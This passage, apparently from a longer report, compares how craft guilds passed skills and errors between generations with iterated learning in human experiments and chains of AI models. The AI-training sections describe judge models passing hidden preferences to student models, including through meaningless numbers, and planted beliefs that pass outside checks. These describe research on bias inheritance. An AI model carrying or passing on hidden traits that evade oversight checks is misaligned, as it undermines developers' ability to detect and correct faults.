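Epstein and Ogilvie disagree less about England. After the Civil War of the 1640s, English guilds kept training people but lost much of the political support they needed to enforce restrictions. Epstein suggests this combination may have given England its technological lead over the Continent. If so, the training helped and the power to exclude did harm, which is close to what Ogilvie would expect.

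### How many outsiders became masters

Prak and colleagues tested how closed guilds were to outsiders by counting who got in. They collected records of more than 100,000 masters in 27 towns and 450,000 apprentices in 21 towns, mostly from 1600 to 1800. If masters were guarding a valuable privilege, they should have reserved it for their own children and neighbours.

| | Masters' children among new masters | Locals among new masters |
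|---|---|---|
| England | rarely above 20% | 45% |
| Low Countries | 27% | 58% |
| German lands | 44% | 38% |

These are averages across guilds, and the two columns cover different guilds. The German figure for masters' children comes from only nine guilds. One of them was in Wildberg, a weaving town of fewer than 2,000 people where over 90% of weavers followed their fathers into the trade. Without Wildberg, the German figure is 36%. Overall, only one guild in seven recruited half or more of its new masters from members' children, and in 61% of guilds most new masters came from outside the town. Guilds in large towns were more open, probably because so many people died there that the towns needed migrants.

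Counting only masters' children misses people who married into the trade. In some places, a man could join the guild by marrying a master's daughter or widow. In the German town of Hildesheim, masters' sons made up 35% of new masters, but together with men who had married into masters' families, they made up the majority.

On the other hand, sons often follow their fathers into a trade without a guild. In industrial Lancashire, more than 60% of textile workers had done so, as had about half of new craftsmen in nineteenth-century London and Barcelona. So a guild in which a quarter of new masters were masters' sons was not obviously closed. London's guilds were not closed to migrants either. Adjusted for the size of each guild, 23% of their new masters in the early seventeenth century came from the city, the same share as among the city's women.

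Ogilvie found a somewhat higher share. In 499 guilds between 1375 and 1860, 37% of members were sons of members, while the averages Prak and colleagues found for each half-century ranged from 21% to 30%. Sons were a minority in both counts. The larger disagreement is about whether such figures can show how open guilds were, because they cover only the people who got in. A guild that admitted ten new masters a year, seven of them outsiders, would look open even if another hundred qualified people wanted to join and couldn't. Ogilvie points out that about 90% of Europeans lived outside towns, and that even in towns guild masters headed only 36% of households.

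Training affects which mistakes a master inherits more than birth does. A migrant who arrived at 14 and learned from the town's masters would pick up the same faulty technique as a master's son. Locals made up 45% of apprentices and 44% of new masters, so many of the outsiders who became masters had probably trained in the town. These counts are therefore a better measure of privilege than of how often new techniques came in.

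### Learning from more than one master

People who had trained elsewhere brought in most new techniques. In Central Europe, it became standard for journeymen to travel from town to town for some time. Guilds ran hostels where local craftsmen could interview them and offer them work. A journeyman saw how other masters worked, and apprentices in each shop could learn from him what his own master had taught him. Towns that thought they had superior methods tried to stop this. Nuremberg made its metalworkers swear not to practise their trade anywhere else, and Venice did the same with its glassmakers, but such bans mostly failed. In the 1630s, English employers lured a Venetian glassmaker to England with five to ten times his old earnings.

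Historians don't know how long most journeymen travelled, and some never did. But de la Croix and colleagues show mathematically why even a little travel could matter. In their model, an apprentice can't tell how good a master is until they have worked together. He learns from one or more masters, has one idea of his own, and uses the best technique he has come across.

The paper measures skill by the cost of production, but an invented scale is easier to follow. Suppose masters' skill is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an apprentice learns from m masters picked at random. Their scores divide the scale into m + 1 gaps, which are equal on average, so

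expected best = 100 × m / (m + 1)

This gives apprentices an average skill of 50 with one master, 67 with two and 80 with four. When these apprentices become masters, the next generation has better teachers to choose from. Average skill stays at 50 if everyone learns from one master, but if everyone learns from four, it rises from 50 to 80, then 94, then more than 98, even though nobody has invented anything.

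This works only if the four masters have different skills. If they are brothers who learned the same technique from their father, the best of the four is no better than the others, and the expected score is 50 again. De la Croix and colleagues call an extended family that trains its own members a clan. In their model, a clan with no new ideas makes no progress, even if many relatives teach each child.

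For guilds and open markets, where apprentices can learn from unrelated masters, the model's rule is

knowledge in the next generation = (m + ν) × knowledge now

where ν (the Greek letter nu) measures how much new ideas add. The researchers chose values to fit what historians know about early economies, including a very small ν of 0.0086. A generation is 25 years.

| Who teaches | Masters per apprentice | Productivity growth per generation |
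|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 1.00 | 0.29% |
| Clan | 1.06 | 0.30% |
| Guild | 1.06 | 2.14% |
| Open market | 1.08 | 2.87% |

An average of 1.06 masters per apprentice means that about six apprentices in a hundred learn from a second master. The researchers used the same average for clans and guilds, so the whole difference in productivity growth between them comes from the variety of what masters know. Over 500 years, productivity would rise by about 6% under clans and 53% under guilds. Guilds do worse than an open market because their members limit the number of apprentices to keep prices up, which also leaves each apprentice with fewer teachers.

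No records show how many masters a typical apprentice learned from, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism. Ogilvie also questions the history behind the model, in which guilds replaced family training in Europe while China kept its clans. European guilds favoured relatives too, especially where extended families were strong. Masters' sons there paid a quarter of the normal local fee, compared with about half elsewhere. In Peking, a survey of 42 guilds found only one that restricted entry to members' sons and brothers. This evidence weakens the comparison between Europe and China, but not the argument that a second teacher adds little if both teachers learned the same things.

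The model also assumes that an apprentice recognises the better technique when he sees it, so learning from several masters corrects only the errors that someone in the workshop can see. If four dyers all use a bright red that fades after ten years, an apprentice won't find the fault by comparing their work. If a fifth dyer has a duller red that lasts, the apprentice may still choose the bright one, especially if the masters who will examine his work prefer it.

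### Privileges and errors

Guild records contain many clear cases of privilege. In the late eighteenth century, every member of the butchers' guild in the Dutch town of 's-Hertogenbosch was the son or son-in-law of a member. The guild admitted some of them as toddlers, so it can't have been judging their skill. The town's meat hall had a fixed number of stalls, and the butchers owned them. In 1770 the commander of the local garrison complained that his soldiers were paying too much for meat, and the town let in outside sellers. The guild objected that the newcomers' meat was poor, and got its privileges back after promising to restrain its prices.

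Guilds that preserved a mistake are much harder to find. Masters who rejected a better method may have known it worked and feared for their income, or they may have sincerely thought it was bad. Only the second is a blind spot, and Epstein notes that the records seldom show which it was.

The small masters and journeymen of London's weavers' guild seem to have fought the ribbon loom out of self-interest. It could make up to eight times as much as a hand loom, which threatened their work. Wealthier masters and merchants introduced it anyway. Danzig had suppressed the same loom around 1579, but that didn't stop it from spreading elsewhere in Europe. An inventor patented it in Holland in 1604, and it reached London about ten years later.

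In the late thirteenth century, makers of fine cloth were right to refuse to use the fulling mill, a water-powered machine for thickening cloth, because the early mills damaged good fabric. Their resistance faded once the machines improved. Historians used to cite the refusal as proof that guilds were blind to progress.

Seventeenth-century Venice comes closer to a real error of judgment. Craftsmen there tried to cut the costs of dyeing, weaving wool and building ships, but state regulators kept stopping them. The merchants who ran the city wanted to protect the quality standards that had made its reputation, even as foreign competitors won customers with cheaper goods. In Epstein's account, the regulators went on applying a standard that had once served the city well but no longer did. They were officials, not the masters who taught the apprentices, so the case shows that an outdated standard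 survived but not that teachers passed it on.

Guild masters may also have been less alike than their shared rules suggest. In 1574 the council of Memmingen, a German town, asked four linen masters how they bleached cloth, and found that their secret methods varied enormously. Such variety makes it less likely that all the masters in a town had the same fault. But secrecy also meant that a master with a poor method, and his apprentices, might never learn of a better one.

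Epstein thinks that a craft cut off from outsiders would eventually become "inbred", making small improvements to the same methods until they yielded little. This is a reasonable inference from how craftsmen learned, but Epstein doesn't measure it. Surviving objects might make that possible. If furniture or paintings from a known line of masters and pupils shared a flaw that took decades to appear, such as a glue that fails, researchers could check whether pupils who had travelled were more likely to have abandoned the method that caused it.

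## How far human institutions are a guide to AI training

In a line of guild masters, as in a line of AI models, each learner studies what an earlier learner produced. Cognitive scientists call this iterated learning. They developed the theory to explain how languages change as each generation learns them from the last, but the same mathematics applies to people and machines.

### Where a chain of learners ends up

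Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, study learners who follow Bayes' rule. Each learner has a prior, which is how likely it considers each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. It then updates:

updated belief ∝ prior belief × probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true

Their simplest example has two languages, A and B, each with a single word that speakers use for some objects and not for others. The languages agree on half of the objects, and speakers make a mistake 5% of the time. Every learner initially gives A a 60% probability and B 40%. The learner watches the previous learner respond to one object, settles on a language, and then responds to an object for the next learner to watch.

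If the languages agree about the object, the belief in A stays at 60%. A response that fits only A raises it to (0.95 × 0.6) / (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4), or 97%, and a response that fits only B lowers it to 7%.

Suppose learners sample from their beliefs, so that one who is 97% sure of A adopts it 97% of the time. A learner then ends up with A 76% of the time after watching a speaker of A, and 36% of the time after watching a speaker of B. This gives

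chance of A in the next generation = 0.36 + 0.40 × chance of A now

This is the earlier formula for inherited traits, with r = 0.40 and s = 0.36. It levels off at 0.36 / 0.60 = 60%, which equals the prior, so the first teacher's language makes no difference in the end. Griffiths and Kalish prove this for any set of hypotheses, provided that all the learners share a prior and the chain can't get stuck on one hypothesis. Each learner weakens the influence of earlier teachers but applies the same prior again.

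The table gives the chance that a learner adopts A when the first teacher speaks B.

| | 1st learner | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners sample from their beliefs | 36% | 50% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Learners pick the likeliest language | 53% | 76% | 87% | 94% | 95% |

Learners who always pick the most likely language adopt A whenever the evidence is unclear, which turns a 60% leaning toward A into 95%. A 51% leaning would have the same result, because it decides the unclear cases the same way. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* concludes that a pattern found in nearly every language needn't reflect a strong bias in the people who learn them. If the two languages disagreed about every object, no case would be unclear, and these learners would end up evenly divided between A and B despite their leaning.

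Griffiths and Kalish note that the usual way of training neural networks can count as a form of picking the most likely hypothesis. Some evidence suggests that networks exaggerate a bias as the theory predicts. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation with 300 generations of ten simple networks each. The networks learned quantity words like "at least three", which still apply when the quantity grows, slightly more easily than others. The meanings were random at first, but over the generations the networks came to produce words of this kind. But *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) notes that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, so the theory predicts the direction of change better than its size.

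Applied to AI, the theory predicts that a quirk peculiar to the first teacher will fade, while a tendency that every model gets from the same pretraining will stay and may grow. But the basic theory doesn't include a judge, and it assumes that each learner learns only from the previous learner's output.

### Chains of people

Experiments with people broadly support the theory. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites one in which each person learned from the previous person's answers how one quantity depends on another. Within four generations, most chains had settled on the rule that the two rise together, whatever rule the first person had learned.

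Thompson and Griffiths (2021), in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, added feedback from the world. They had 1,000 people design virtual arrowheads in chains of ten. Each person briefly saw the previous person's design, rebuilt it from memory, and then tried variations in four practice hunts that showed how much food each one earned. Another 250 people only rebuilt designs from memory, which revealed the shape that people tended to expect. The theory predicts that

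final design = expected design + β × (best design − expected design)

where β is 0 if only the bias matters and 1 if only the results do. It came out at about a third. Where the best width was 28 pixels from the expected one, the chains therefore covered only about 9 of those pixels. They stopped improving after the third generation, although the best design was meant to be easy to find. People earned an average of 950 calories when the best design was close to what they expected and 856 when it was furthest away. Feedback therefore corrected only part of the bias, though four tries per person is very little feedback.

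A bias can grow while accuracy improves. Hardy, Thompson and colleagues, in *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, showed people 100 green and blue dots for one second and asked which colour was more common. Some people earned a bonus for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered. Working alone, they chose that colour 56.2% of the time. When they could see how a previous group with the same bonus had judged the same dots, they chose it 61.8% of the time. Their accuracy also rose, from 60.8% to 64.6%, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the growth in bias. Showing people a more representative sample of earlier judgments reduced that growth.

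These chains all consist of people with similar biases. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues found in *When extremists win* that a chain of people with different biases doesn't settle on their average, because the most biased learners have too much influence. For example, suppose nine learners in ten copy their teacher exactly, and the tenth always adopts belief A, whatever they were taught. After the first learner of the second kind, everyone in the chain holds A. Bringing in an outsider can therefore remove a fault from the chain, but it can also spread a new one.

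### Chains of language models

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024), Ren, Guo and colleagues applied the theory to language models and added a check that each model's hypothesis must pass before the model teaches the next one. They prove that if all the models share a prior and pick the most likely hypothesis, the chain of models settles on a hypothesis that the prior favours among those that pass the check.

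In their first experiment, the researchers gave a model examples of which objects switched on a light. The model stated a rule and wrote new examples for another copy of itself, with no change to its weights. To plant a bias, the researchers named one object "screen" and added an irrelevant instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. Over the generations, the models generally became more confident that the screen did not switch on the light, especially when the examples gave little evidence either way.

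The researchers then had an outside program check each rule against eight original examples. With one version of GPT-3.5, the average number of examples that the final rule got right rose from 5.6 to 7.4. But the share of chains that ended with the planted belief also rose, from 80% to 100%, and it rose or stayed the same for all four models tested this way. The eight examples fitted the rule with or without that belief, so the check couldn't detect it. The planted belief happened to be correct in this experiment, but a false one that fitted the examples would have passed too.

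A check that targets the bias works better, but someone has to notice the bias first. When a model invented acronyms from its own earlier examples, the share that were common words rose from 20% to about 94% in one setting. When the researchers gave it only the uncommon acronyms as examples, the share ended at 25%. They also trained Llama-2-7B with repeated rounds of DPO, using another model to judge which answers were more helpful, and the answers kept getting longer. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed this growth without much loss of helpfulness.

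Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two models over ten generations, restarting from the original model each time so only the generated text carried over. They measured how consistently the text expressed similar meanings in similar sentence structures. The score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. A chain that started with unusually regular text peaked at 0.54 and ended at 0.33, close to the other chain, as the theory predicts. They prevented the decline by discarding the 30% of text in each generation that a larger model rated worst on tasks such as answering questions about the text, but discarding a random 30% didn't prevent it.

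### Four kinds of succession

The table compares AI training with the three human institutions. Its entries describe typical cases, and each has exceptions.

| | Hiring | Universities | Guilds | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's role | Selects | Trains some candidates, then selects | Trains and examines | Selects and often writes the training data, which changes the student's weights |
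| Independent lines | Many employers | Many universities, but a few train most staff | Many towns and trades | A few base models |
| Outsiders | Arrive every year, often with similar backgrounds | From a quarter to nine tenths of staff, depending on the country | Many migrants, often trained in the town | Human data and other companies' models, in unknown amounts |
| Correction by results | Slow where performance is hard to measure | Partial, through outside review | Customers notice visible faults | Fast in code and mathematics, weak elsewhere |
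| Time per generation | Years | A decade or more | About 25 years | Months |
| Inspection and restarting | Interviews, no restart | Published work, no restart | Masterpieces, no restart | Repeatable tests, restart from saved models |

### Why inheritance may be stronger in AI

The biggest difference is that in AI training, the evaluator's choices change the student that produces the next candidates. Suppose an employer compares applicants two at a time from a pool that is half type A, and picks A in 60% of mixed pairs. Half of the pairs are mixed, so 55% of recruits are type A. The figure is the same the next year because schools and universities refill the pool with the same mix. In the earlier example, a judge model with the same preference raised type A's share from 50% to 89% in ten rounds, because the candidates were the student's own answers and each round of choices changed what the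 student wrote next.

Guild masters and professors train their successors too, but they can't adjust an apprentice's brain directly, and they never start out as similar to their pupils as two copies of a model are to each other. That shared starting point lets a judge model pass on its preference for an animal through meaningless numbers, and nothing in the guild or university evidence resembles this. An apprentice could copy a habit his master never mentioned, but presumably only if it showed in the master's work.

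AI models also have fewer independent lineages than guilds did. If the dyers in one town used a bad method, dyers elsewhere might not, but many AI products are built on the same few base models, the pretrained models that developers adapt for different uses. Even models from separate companies share many errors, as the comparisons of judges from different families showed. American universities are a closer parallel than guilds, since a few of them train most academics. A department can hire outsiders who all trained at the same place, and a developer can likewise choose an outside judge that shares its own model's blind spots.

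Short generations give a fault more chances to spread before anyone finds it. A guild generation lasted about 25 years, so masters who used a red dye that faded after ten would still be in charge when the fault showed. If a developer replaced its judge every four months, a fault that took a year to notice would already have passed through three generations. Similarly, GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause of the goblins. A trait that grows by 10% per generation takes about 175 years to double with 25-year generations, but just over two years with four-month ones. Corrections can spread just as fast, so the important factor is how many generations pass before someone notices the fault.

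Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, prove that training each learner slightly longer than the one before can keep a chain of learners from losing what it was taught. Training sets can keep growing in a way that apprenticeships couldn't. This would help a line of models keep its knowledge, though it could also preserve a mistake.

### Why it may be weaker

A university that regrets 30 years of appointments can't return to the staff it had before, but an AI developer can save every model and start again from an earlier one. Restarting this way mostly stopped traits from growing in the experiments by Roe and colleagues. In the chains that Guo and colleagues studied, however, the text got worse even though every generation restarted from the original model. If a developer restores old weights and then trains them on the latest model's answers, those answers can still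 pass on an inherited fault, so the developer may need to go back to earlier data as well.

Developers can also run experiments that are impossible with people. They can train two students from identical weights with different judges, as Kim and Choi did, and attribute the difference to the judging. Researchers who study people have to rely on natural experiments, such as the Spanish lottery for evaluators, or on statistical corrections that may miss the real cause. Developers therefore have little excuse for not knowing how much a particular judge passes on.

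Repeatable tests make correction easier too. The arrowhead designers had four practice hunts each, while the AI agents that repaired faults in small models could try dozens of methods and test each one. With more and better feedback, a line of models might get much more than a third of the way to the best answer. This advantage applies only when there is a test for the fault, as the planted belief about the screen shows.

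Evaluators are also easier to replace in AI training than in human institutions. French mathematicians had to persuade a whole profession to stop appointing their own students, while a developer can swap the judge model between training runs. A judge from another model family helps more against hidden preferences than against shared errors. Navarro and colleagues found that one strongly biased evaluator can outweigh several mildly biased ones, which is a reason to test a new judge before relying on it.

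### Parallels that fail

Much of what guilds did, such as charging entry fees, makes sense only because their members had incomes to protect. A judge model earns nothing from keeping competitors out. When AI judges favour the output of related models, the evidence fits a preference for familiar writing better than it fits self-interest. AI training therefore has no clear counterpart to remedies aimed at privilege, such as lower fees or open admission. It does have counterparts to remedies that change what the next generation learns from, such as having journeymen travel to work under other masters.

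People decide where to apply and whether to move, which affects who ends up in charge. Student models make no such decisions, so this part of the comparison doesn't carry over to AI either. The measured effects, such as a 15% gap in publications or a ninefold advantage in appointments, can't supply a value of r for AI because they don't measure what share of a teacher's errors the pupils repeat.

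Companies' self-interest could still play a part. A developer may find it cheaper to use its own model as a judge than to pay people or a competitor, and may not want to send unreleased work to outsiders. The company would then be excluding outside judges for reasons similar to a guild master's, even though the model doing the judging has nothing to gain.
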